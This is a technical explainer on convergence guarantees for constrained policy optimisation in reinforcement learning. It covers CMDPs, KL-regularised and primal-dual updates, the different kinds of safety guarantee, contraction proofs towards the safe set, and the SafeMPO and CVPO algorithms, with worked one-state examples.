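# Convergence guarantees for constrained policy optimisation under safety constraints

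## The constrained problem and the kinds of guarantee

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In constrained policy optimisation, some actions also incur a cost, such as damage to a factory robot or injury to people near it, and the system has to collect reward while keeping its expected total cost below a fixed limit. Training consists of many small changes to the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Whether those changes lead to a policy that respects the limit, how quickly they do so, and what happens during training are mathematical questions whose answers depend a good deal on how convergence is defined.

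### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a cost limit $d$. Write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its expected discounted reward and cost are

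$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The task is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ over the safe set, which consists of the policies with $J_c(\pi)\le d$. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allowed any number of costs, each with its own limit, and *CSPO* (2026) still uses this formulation. Other papers replace the cost with a utility that must stay above a threshold. This is the same problem with the sign reversed, so their results appear here in terms of costs.

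In this setting, a policy is "safe" if its expected total cost stays within a limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) lists several other constraints: on the average cost per step, on the probability that a run's total cost stays under a bound, or on the cost of each step. A limit on the expected total is weaker than a limit on every step because harmless runs can offset harmful ones in the average.

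A problem with one state and one decision shows most of this. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the cautious action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.3. A policy is then the probability $p$ of taking the risky action, and $J_r$ and $J_c$ both equal $p$. The safe set is $p \le 0.3$, and the best safe policy is $p=0.3$. Under that policy, three runs in ten still incur the full cost on average. If the limit of 0.3 applied to the cost of every step instead of the expected cost, only $p=0$ would be safe.

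### Small steps, measured by KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two policies in the same state it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. In the one-state problem, the divergence of $p=0$ from $p=0.3$ is $\log(1/0.7)$, about 0.36. The divergence of $p=0.3$ from $p=0$ is infinite, because $p=0.3$ gives positive probability to an action that $p=0$ never takes.

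An update also needs to know which actions are worth taking more often. The usual measure is the advantage $A_r^{\pi}(s,a)$: the expected total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, minus the expected total from following $\pi$ straight away. The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity for the cost. A KL-regularised update chooses, in each state, the distribution $\pi'$ that maximises

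$$\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $A$ may be the reward advantage or a combination of reward and cost, and a larger step size $\eta$ allows a larger move. The problem has an exact solution, and *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) derives it for a close variant in a few lines. Attach a variable $\nu$ to the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi'(a\mid s)$ to zero:

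$$A^{\pi}(s,a)-\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}+1\Big)-\nu=0.$$

Solving for $\pi'$ gives $\pi(a\mid s)\exp(\eta A^{\pi}(s,a))$ times a factor that is the same for every action. That factor can only be whatever makes the probabilities sum to one, so

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta A^{\pi}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta A^{\pi}(s,b)\big)}.$$

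The objective is strictly concave in $\pi'$, so this stationary point is the maximum. The new policy reweights each action's old probability by the exponential of its scaled advantage. An action with probability zero therefore stays at zero, which is one reason theorems usually start from a policy that gives every action positive probability.

The same formula appears under other names. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) presents it as a case of mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that measure step length by a divergence suited to the problem. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that it coincides with the natural policy gradient, a gradient step measured in KL divergence, when the policy is a tabular softmax. Such a policy has one free parameter for each state and action, and its probabilities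 are proportional to the exponentials of the parameters. Other algorithms replace the penalty with a hard KL limit on each update, also known as a trust region.

None of this makes a step safe. In the one-state problem with $p=0.2$ and $\eta=1$, the reward advantages of the two actions differ by 1, so an update that ignores the cost multiplies the odds of the risky action by $e$. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.68, and $p$ rises to about 0.40. The divergence of the new policy from the old is only 0.11, but the policy has moved from well inside the safe set to well outside it.

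### What a new policy will cost

To do better, an algorithm has to predict the cost of a policy it has not yet run. The tool for this is the performance difference identity, which Achiam and his co-authors credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). It is easiest to write with the occupancy measure of a policy, the discounted count of how often the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$q^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr(s_0=s,\,a_0=a\mid\pi)+\gamma\,\Pr(s_1=s,\,a_1=a\mid\pi)+\gamma^2\,\Pr(s_2=s,\,a_2=a\mid\pi)+\cdots$$

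The identity is then

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}q^{\pi'}(s,a)\,A_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The proof uses $V_c^{\pi}(s)$, the expected total discounted cost of following $\pi$ from state $s$. The cost advantage is the expected value of $c(s,a)+\gamma V_c^{\pi}(s')-V_c^{\pi}(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. When these terms are discounted and summed along a run of the new policy $\pi'$, the costs add up to $J_c(\pi')$ in expectation. The $V$ terms cancel in pairs except for the one at the starting state, which contributes $-J_c(\pi)$.

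The old policy's cost advantages give the new policy's cost exactly when they are weighted by the new policy's state visits, which have not yet been observed. In practice, algorithms keep the new policy's action probabilities but substitute the old policy's state visits. Achiam and colleagues bounded the resulting error by a quantity proportional to the square root of the average KL divergence between the two policies. A KL limit therefore helps with safety as well as stability, because two policies that act alike visit much the same states, so a prediction made from old data still roughly holds. With a single state, the substitution causes no error, and the identity reduces to $p'(1-p)-(1-p')p=p'-p$.

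### A convex problem in the wrong coordinates

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Most convergence proofs in optimisation rely on convexity, but the safe set of a CMDP is convex in one description and generally not in the others.

Occupancy measures are the good description. A non-negative table of numbers $q(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it balances the flow through each state:

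$$\sum_a q(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a'),$$

where $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ from $s'$ after action $a'$. These conditions are linear in $q$. The expected cost is $\sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, which is linear too, so the cost limit adds just one more linear inequality. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this argument, in a setting with a fixed number of steps, to prove that the safe set is a convex polytope, a region with finitely many flat sides. Finding the best safe policy becomes a linear programme, and the policy follows from its solution by division: $\pi(a\mid s)=q(s,a)/\sum_{b}q(s,b)$. For a small problem with known transition probabilities that settles the matter. A neural network that controls a robot has no such table, and training has to change the policy directly.

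The problem is no longer convex when written in terms of policies or network parameters. Ding and colleagues gave an example in their natural policy gradient paper, restated here in terms of costs. A system can stop or continue. If it continues, it reaches a second state with the same choice, and it incurs a cost of 1 only if it continues again. The expected cost is therefore the product of the two probabilities of continuing. Suppose the limit is 0.1. A policy that continues with probability 10/11 in the first state and 1/11 in the second has an expected cost of 10/121, about 0.083, as does the policy with these probabilities swapped. Both are safe, but the policy halfway between them continues with probability 1/2 in each state and has an expected cost of 0.25, which exceeds the limit. The midpoint in softmax parameters is the same policy, so the safe set is not convex in those parameters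 either.

Averaging the two occupancy measures instead keeps the cost at 0.083, because it is equivalent to tossing a coin once at the start and following the chosen policy to the end. The single policy with that averaged occupancy measure continues with probability 1/2 in the first state and about 0.17 in the second. The two methods differ because the occupancy measures reflect which policy reaches the second state more often, which a plain average of the action probabilities ignores.

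The constrained problem is generally not convex in the policy, which causes difficulties for algorithms that work on policies directly. Following the gradient may lead to a local optimum. Projection, which replaces a point with the nearest point of a set, may have several answers when the set is not convex. Successful proofs tend to recover the hidden linear structure through occupancy measures or the performance difference identity.

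### Why the best policy may have to be random

An unconstrained Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises and is optimal from every state at once. Neither property is guaranteed once a constraint is added. In the one-state problem, the two deterministic policies are $p=0$, which earns no reward, and $p=1$, which is unsafe, so the optimum, $p=0.3$, is random. This happens because the constraint applies to an average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) draws the same contrast. With a constraint on the average, mixing a high-reward action that violates it with a safe one can be strictly better than either, whereas randomising gains nothing under a constraint that must hold at every step.

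*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-state example in which the best policy in one state depends on how often runs start in the other. Only the first step affects reward and safety, and the expected safety score must be at least zero. Runs that start in the right-hand state receive a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1 whatever they do. Runs that start in the left-hand state can stay, which scores 0 on both, or move, which gives a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. If three quarters of runs start on the left, the runs that start on the right add 0.25 to the expected safety score, so the best policy moves from the left-hand state one time in three. If 60% start on the left, the others add 0.4 and the best policy moves two times in three. Because of this dependence, a convergence proof cannot treat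 each state as a separate small problem, as many proofs for unconstrained problems and two-player games do.

### The multiplier

The most common way to handle the limit is to put a price on the cost. The Lagrangian of the problem is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and the weight $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The policy tries to make $L$ large, while the multiplier moves so as to make it small. It rises when the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy meets it with room to spare. A primal-dual method updates the two in turn or at the same time. In the KL-regularised version the policy update has $A_r-\lambda A_c$ in the exponent, and the multiplier moves by a small step proportional to $J_c(\pi)-d$, stopping at zero.

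For a non-convex problem there is normally no reason to expect that the best price leads back to the best constrained reward. Here it does. The problem is linear in occupancy measures, so maximising over policies and minimising over multipliers give the same value in either order. The theorems usually add the Slater condition: some policy $\bar\pi$ has a cost of at most $d-\xi$ for some positive $\xi$, the slack. With $\pi^*$ the best safe policy, the slack caps the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$,

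$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

At $\lambda^*$ the maximum of $L$ over policies equals $J_r(\pi^*)$, and $\bar\pi$ achieves at least $J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi$, so $\lambda^* \le (J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi))/\xi$. This bound lets an algorithm confine its multiplier to a known interval, which widens as the slack $\xi$ shrinks.

In most applications the Slater condition is mild, since someone usually knows a very cautious policy. It can fail when constraints conflict. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example with one state and two actions, where each action incurs a different kind of cost. The discounted totals of the two costs always sum to 2, and each has a limit of 1. Only the policy that picks each action half the time meets both limits, and it meets them with equality.

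In the one-state problem with limit 0.3, the Lagrangian is $(1-\lambda)p+0.3\lambda$. The best response is $p=1$ when $\lambda<1$ and $p=0$ when $\lambda>1$. At the optimal multiplier, $\lambda=1$, every $p$ is equally good. The cautious policy has slack 0.3, so the cap on the multiplier is $0.3/0.3=1$, which is tight. But knowing the correct multiplier is not enough to find the correct policy. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, an ordinary solver would return one of the two deterministic policies, and a KL-regularised update would leave $p$ unchanged. Ding and colleagues discuss this problem in the last-iterate paper as the "scalarization fallacy". Because of it, the multiplier has to keep changing during training, which causes other problems.

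### Four kinds of guarantee

Suppose training produces policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$. At least four different statements about their cost count as safety guarantees in this literature. The table lists each statement with an undesirable sequence of values of $p$ that satisfies it in the problem with limit 0.3.

| Guarantee | Condition on cost | An unwelcome sequence that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
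| Per-update bound | Each update ends at most a known amount above $d$ | 0.35 for ever, if the amount is 0.05 |
| Average-iterate | The mean of $J_c(\pi_1),\dots,J_c(\pi_T)$ is at most $d+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ shrinking as $T$ grows | 0, 0.6, 0, 0.6, … |
| Last-iterate | $J_c(\pi_T)$ is at most $d+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ shrinking as $T$ grows | 1 for a thousand updates, then a slow fall to 0.3 |
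| Safety of every intermediate policy | $J_c(\pi_t)\le d$ for every $t$ | 0 for ever |

A per-update bound limits the damage from one step but does not determine where the sequence ends up, whereas an average-iterate guarantee covers the long run. The earliest convergence theorems for primal-dual methods applied to the policies themselves but gave no rate. Most of the later theorems that give a rate of convergence to the best safe policy are of the average-iterate type. The alternating sequence shows how little such a guarantee can establish about any single policy. Its average cost and average reward are both exactly 0.3, and no safe policy can earn a higher reward. By both averages the algorithm has solved the problem, yet every second policy incurs twice the permitted cost, and the final policy is either useless or unsafe, depending on when training stops.

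The sequence is made up, but this behaviour does occur. While the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1, $p$ rises. Once $p$ passes 0.3, $\lambda$ starts to rise too, but it only pushes $p$ down after passing 1, and by then $p$ is far too high. The same thing then happens in reverse. With very small steps and a start near the solution, the pair $(p,\lambda)$ circles $(0.3,\,1)$ in a closed loop without getting closer. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard primal-dual method on a similar constrained problem with two actions and plotted the oscillation.

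One could deploy the average itself. The theorems apply to a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each run. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw. Drawing from the alternating sequence, for example, gives $p=0.6$ half the time. Averaging the action probabilities into one policy works with a single state, where it gives 0.3, but with more states it can fail, as it did for the two safe policies whose midpoint had a cost of 0.25.

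A last-iterate guarantee concerns the final policy, which is normally the one people deploy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes current work on primal-dual methods as aiming for such guarantees for several constraints at once, at rates that do not depend on the number of states and actions. Without a rate, a proof that the cost converges does not limit how far it can overshoot in a finite training run. Proofs with a rate typically track some distance to the solution and show that it shrinks. If each update shrinks that distance by at least a fixed factor, the update is a contraction. One can compensate for the leftover $\varepsilon$ by training against a slightly stricter limit, which sacrifices some reward, provided that some policy can meet that limit.

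If the system learns by acting in the real world, the policies it uses during training can also do harm, and only a guarantee that every intermediate policy is safe rules that out. This guarantee implies nothing about reward, since an algorithm that always stays at $p=0$ satisfies it. It also requires a safe policy to start from. Given one, an update derived by Achiam and colleagues keeps every later policy within the limit by including a penalty for the largest error that the KL divergence allows at each step. With discount factors close to 1, the penalty is so large that the steps become very small, so the algorithm they ran replaces it with a limit on the KL divergence and accepts a bounded violation of the constraint.

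## Repeated KL-regularised steps that contract towards the safe set

When a policy starts out unsafe, the simplest remedy is to ignore the reward temporarily and apply KL-regularised updates that only reduce the cost. If the costs are accurate and some policy is safe by a positive margin, these updates reach the safe set within a number of steps that can be bounded in advance. The proof below applies the standard analysis of mirror descent to the question of when a policy becomes safe, and is not taken from any of the papers cited here. With a single state, it takes only a few lines.

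### The proof with one state

With one state, the expected cost is $J_c(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,c(a)$. The cost advantage of an action is its cost minus a constant, which cancels in the normalisation, so the update against cost is

$$\pi'(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,e^{-\eta c(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi(b)\,e^{-\eta c(b)}.$$

Differentiating the new policy's expected cost with respect to the step size gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}J_c(\pi')=-\sum_a\pi'(a)\,c(a)^2+\Big(\sum_a\pi'(a)\,c(a)\Big)^2=-\mathrm{Var}_{\pi'}(c).$$

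The expected cost therefore falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under the policy. It stops falling only when every action the policy still takes has the same cost. In the running example the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but 0.09 at $p=0.9$, so a policy that almost always takes the risky action improves slowly at first. The variance alone does not give a convenient bound on how long the policy takes to become safe.

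The KL divergence from a fixed safe policy does. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy with slack $\xi$, so that $J_c(\bar\pi)\le d-\xi$. Taking logarithms of the update gives $\log(\pi'(a)/\pi(a))=-\eta c(a)-\log Z$. Average this over the actions of $\bar\pi$, then over those of $\pi'$, and subtract one result from the other. The $\log Z$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi')=\eta\big(J_c(\pi')-J_c(\bar\pi)\big)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi).$$

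This is the three-point inequality, which holds with equality for this update. The convergence proofs in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) start from the general version, which applies to any divergence of the mirror-descent type.

Now suppose the new policy is still unsafe. Then $J_c(\pi')>d$, the cost difference on the right is more than $\xi$, and the divergence from $\bar\pi$ falls by more than $\eta\xi$. A divergence cannot go below zero, so the number of updates that end in an unsafe policy is less than

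$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_0)}{\eta\,\xi}.$$

Since the cost never rises, a policy that has entered the safe set stays there. Until the policy enters the safe set, the update is a contraction. Each step reduces the divergence by at least $\eta\xi$, and the divergence never exceeds its starting value $D_0$, so each step multiplies it by at most $1-\eta\xi/D_0$.

In the running example, the policy starts at $p=0.9$, the step size is 0.5, and $\bar\pi$ is the cautious policy $p=0$, which has slack 0.3. Each update multiplies the odds of the risky action by $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61.

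| Updates made | $p$ | Divergence of $p=0$ from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.309 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.214 | 0.24 |

The seventh update reaches the safe set. The bound is $2.30/(0.5\times0.3)$, or about 15.4, so it allows up to fifteen updates that end in an unsafe policy, but only six do. The bound is loose because it is based on a fall of only 0.15 per update, whereas the first update produces a fall of 0.44. A larger step size would need fewer updates, and $\eta=4$ would need only one, but that update would leave $p$ at 0.14, well below the permitted 0.3, and so give up more reward than necessary.

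### Adding the reward

With the reward included, the exponent of the update becomes $\eta(r-\lambda c)$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The same algebra gives a fall in the divergence of

$$\eta\Big[\lambda\big(J_c(\pi')-J_c(\bar\pi)\big)-\big(J_r(\pi')-J_r(\bar\pi)\big)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi).$$

In the running example reward and cost are the same number, so the bracket is $(\lambda-1)p'$. The policy therefore moves towards the safe set only if $\lambda>1$, and it moves faster when $\lambda$ is larger. It takes seven updates with $\lambda=2$, as in the table, and thirteen with $\lambda=1.5$.

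In general, an unsafe policy moves closer to $\bar\pi$ whenever $\lambda\xi$ is at least the extra reward it earns over $\bar\pi$. A multiplier greater than the largest possible extra reward divided by the slack always suffices. Here that threshold is $1/0.3$, or about 3.3. This is higher than the problem requires because the bound also covers a policy that earns the full reward while only just exceeding the limit.

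With a fixed multiplier above 1, though, $p$ keeps falling past the limit towards 0, which is why primal-dual methods keep adjusting the multiplier.

### When the argument fails

The bound is finite only if $\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_0)$ is finite, so the starting policy must give positive probability to every action that $\bar\pi$ takes. The bound grows only logarithmically as these probabilities shrink. Starting from $p=0.999999$, the bound is 92 unsafe updates, and the policy becomes safe at the 30th update.

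The cost estimates also have to be roughly accurate. If the estimate for each action is off by at most $e$, the guaranteed fall shrinks from $\eta\xi$ to $\eta(\xi-2e)$, which is positive as long as $e$ is less than half the slack.

Without slack, the updates are no longer guaranteed to reach the safe set in finitely many steps. For example, if the cost limit were 0, the only safe policy would be $p=0$, and the updates would approach it but never reach it. However, summing the three-point inequality over $T$ updates shows that the final policy's cost exceeds that of any comparison policy $\bar\pi$ by at most $\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_0)/(\eta T)$. If $\bar\pi$ meets the limit exactly, the violation therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$.

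### Many states

With many states, the same update runs in each state, with the cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ replacing the cost. The update moves probability towards actions with a lower cost advantage, so the average cost advantage under the new policy is at most zero in every state. By the performance difference identity, the change in expected cost is the sum of these averages, weighted by how often the new policy visits each state. The expected cost therefore never rises, whatever the step size.

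Comparison with the safe policy is harder, because the identity then weights each state by how often $\bar\pi$ visits it. Write $\bar q(s)$ for the discounted number of those visits and define the distance

$$D(\pi)=\sum_s\bar q(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Applying the three-point inequality in each state and adding up with these weights gives

$$D(\pi)-D(\pi')\ \ge\ \eta\big(J_c(\pi)-J_c(\bar\pi)\big)-\eta\sum_s\bar q(s)\big(V_c^{\pi}(s)-V_c^{\pi'}(s)\big).$$

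The last term is new. It appears because the new policy's average advantage in a state is never below the change in expected cost from that state, which also includes improvements made later in the run. When one adds the inequality over many updates, these terms cancel in pairs except for the first and last. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, what remains is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The number of unsafe policies, counting the starting one, is then less than

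$$\frac{D(\pi_0)}{\eta\,\xi}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi}.$$

A larger step size reduces only the first part. With $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted total cost can be as high as 100, and if the slack is 10, the second part alone allows 1,000 unsafe policies. The second part appears only when there is more than one state, because the advantages are calculated as if the agent returned to the old policy after one action, so each round of updates changes the advantages used in the next.

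Because of the extra term, $D$ can also rise during an update, so $D$ alone is not guaranteed to contract. Arda and Eryilmaz recover a contraction by adding the gap between the current cost and the lowest possible cost to a scaled divergence of the optimal policy from the current one. They study the long-run average cost per step, where the starting state has no lasting influence. The speed of contraction depends on $\bar\chi$, the largest ratio, over all states and updates, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state to the share the current policy spends there. If the step size grows by a factor of at least $\bar\chi/(\bar\chi-1)$ at each update, each update multiplies the sum by at most $1-1/\bar\chi$. When an optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the current policy spends 0.1%, $\bar\chi$ is at least 100 and the guaranteed shrinkage is at most 1% per update.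 The method does not require knowing $\bar\chi$ in advance, since doubling the step size at each update gives the same guarantee with $\bar\chi$ replaced by $\max(\bar\chi, 2)$.

Errors in the estimated costs put a floor on the guaranteed optimality gap, but in their analysis the growing steps do not raise that floor. Their theorem covers minimising a cost with no limit on it. It extends easily to a limit, because a policy is safe once its gap to the lowest possible cost is smaller than the largest available slack. The number of updates needed then grows with $\log(1/\xi)$ rather than $1/\xi$, provided the error floor is below the slack.

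Reducing the cost first can also limit the reward permanently. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with a cost limit of zero. In the first state, action $a$ leads to a second state, where one action risks a cost and the other is safe. The best policy takes $a$ and then the safe action. But as long as the policy sometimes takes the risky action, going to the second state adds to the expected cost, so an update that only reduces cost never makes $a$ more probable. The policy never reaches a cost of exactly zero, so the method never starts improving the reward, which stays capped by the starting policy's probability of taking $a$.

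Wagner and colleagues' remedy is to require only a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available within a KL limit, and to use the remaining freedom to increase reward. For finite problems and exact updates, they prove that the cost converges to its minimum for any $\beta$ up to 1, and that for $\beta$ strictly below 1 the reward also converges to the best value among minimum-cost policies. The proof is by contradiction. Costs never rise, and some subsequence of the policies approaches a limit policy. If that policy did not have minimal cost, a lower-cost policy would lie strictly within its KL limit, and eventually within the KL limit of policies in the subsequence too. Achieving a fixed fraction of the available reduction would then take the cost below the value it converges to. The proof gives no convergence rate, but it allows any starting policy, even $p=1$. They measure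 the divergence of the old policy from the new one, which stays finite when the new policy tries an action that the old one never took.

### SafeMPO: solve first, then copy

These proofs all treat the policy as a table whose entries an algorithm can set freely. A neural network shares parameters across states, so changing its output in one state changes it in others. A common workaround is to compute the improved action probabilities directly for a sample of states, whether or not the network can produce them, and then train the network to imitate them. The first step is called nonparametric because it does not involve the network's parameters.

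In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) use this division to improve safety gradually, whereas methods such as PCPO project each policy straight onto the safe set. Their algorithm solves a nonparametric surrogate problem whose solution is guaranteed to contract towards the safe set, then clones that solution into a neural network. They also give general guarantees of convergence to the safe set for incremental systems of this class. The one-state proof above is not theirs, but it shows one way such a contraction can arise. They report that the approach makes training more stable, especially early on, when the policy has not yet learned where the constraint boundaries are. In difficult constrained environments, even the simplest algorithm derived from their theory matched or outperformed highly tuned baselines.

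### CVPO: a constrained solution in closed form

Constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO) is an earlier algorithm with the same two stages. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) derived it from probabilistic inference in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They treat success at the task as an event already observed and ask which safe actions most probably led to it. The two stages are named after those of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating a distribution and fitting parameters to it.

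The E-step looks for the action distribution $q$ that maximises expected reward subject to the cost limit $d$ and a KL limit, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_i)\le\delta_E$, around the current network policy $\pi_i$. Unlike a contracting step, it aims to satisfy the cost limit straight away. The solution is

$$q^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda^*Q_c(s,a)}{\tau^*}\Big),$$

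where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the expected total reward and cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_i$ afterwards. This is the familiar KL-regularised update, with $1/\tau^*$ as the step size. The algorithm chooses the multiplier and the step size afresh at every update, by minimising

$$g(\tau,\lambda)=\lambda d+\tau\delta_E+\tau\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i}\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\tau}\Big)\Big].$$

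This problem is convex and has only two unknowns, regardless of the number of states. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ both vary across actions, the two are not proportional, and $\lambda$ stays finite. For continuous actions, the algorithm samples actions in each state and computes a weight for each.

The closed form requires some strictly safe distribution to lie within the KL limit of the current policy, which is a local version of the Slater condition. In the running example with $\delta_E=0.1$, this holds only when $p$ is below about 0.52. At $p=0.9$, the nearest safe policy is at a divergence of 1.03, so the E-step has no solution and the optimal multiplier is infinite. An algorithm can then only reduce cost and try again, as in the table above.

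The E-step's safety guarantee is also weaker when there is more than one state. The optimisation holds the state distribution fixed to stay convex, and in practice the states come from a buffer of past experience, so the E-step keeps only a predicted cost within the limit.

In the M-step, the network learns to give high probability to the actions that $q^*$ favours, subject to a second KL limit, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_{i+1})\le\delta_M$. The M-step includes no cost constraint. Liu and colleagues prove several guarantees for the two stages together:

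- The reward of $q$, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the network policy, never falls, as long as the local Slater condition holds at successive updates.
- If $\pi_i$ is safe, the next network policy exceeds the cost limit by at most $\big[(1-\gamma)+\sqrt{2\delta_M}\,\gamma\big]\,m/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $m$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.
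- If $\pi_i$ is safe and $\delta_M<\delta_E$, the E-step after a bad M-step still has a safe solution, because $\pi_i$ itself remains within the KL limit.
- For Gaussian policies and sufficiently small KL limits, the same is true after two bad M-steps if $\delta_M<\delta_E/8$.

The bound on the excess applies to a single update and can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta_M=0.001$, it is about 543 times $m$. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when $m$ is below about 0.18.

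The recovery guarantee is more useful, but the one-state problem shows its limits. Suppose $\delta_E=0.1$ and $\delta_M=0.05$, and a bad M-step moves the network from $p=0.3$ to $p=0.45$, which $\delta_M$ allows. The policy $p=0.3$ is at a divergence of only 0.05, so the next E-step recovers it. A second bad M-step can move the network to $p=0.60$. From there the E-step can get no lower than about $p=0.38$, so it cannot reach a safe policy. The guarantee for two steps therefore needs a much smaller $\delta_M$. Even when the E-step recovers a safe $q$, the network is safe again only if the next M-step copies $q$ well.

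Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five tasks with simulated robots that had to circle within boundaries, reach goals among obstacles, or press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. They compared it with the method of Achiam and colleagues and with several primal-dual algorithms, using ten random seeds. CVPO kept closer to the cost limit than most of the baselines while earning high rewards. It accumulated 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations than algorithms that learn only from fresh data did to reach the same reward, though some of that advantage must come from its reuse of old data. Over the last fifth of training, at least three quarters of its measured costs were below the limit. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that CVPO satisfies the constraint state by state, but the costs were measured over whole runs, and up to a quarter of them were above the limit. The layout of the goal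 tasks was also fixed to speed up training, so those results do not test how the policy handles a new arrangement of obstacles. Liu and colleagues consider the extra computation for the E-step to be the method's main drawback.

### What copying does to the proof

The contraction argument concerns the exact solution $q$, while the next update starts from the network's policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$. With one state, the two distances to the safe policy are related by

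$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_{\text{new}})=\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|q)+\sum_a\bar\pi(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}.$$

The last term is the copying error. While $q$ is unsafe, the guaranteed progress per update is $\eta\xi$ minus this error, and if the error is regularly larger than $\eta\xi$, the proof no longer shows that the policy ever becomes safe. Even when $q$ is safe, the copy may be unsafe. For costs between 0 and 1, the copy's expected cost can exceed that of $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_{\text{new}})/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 allows an excess of up to 0.1.

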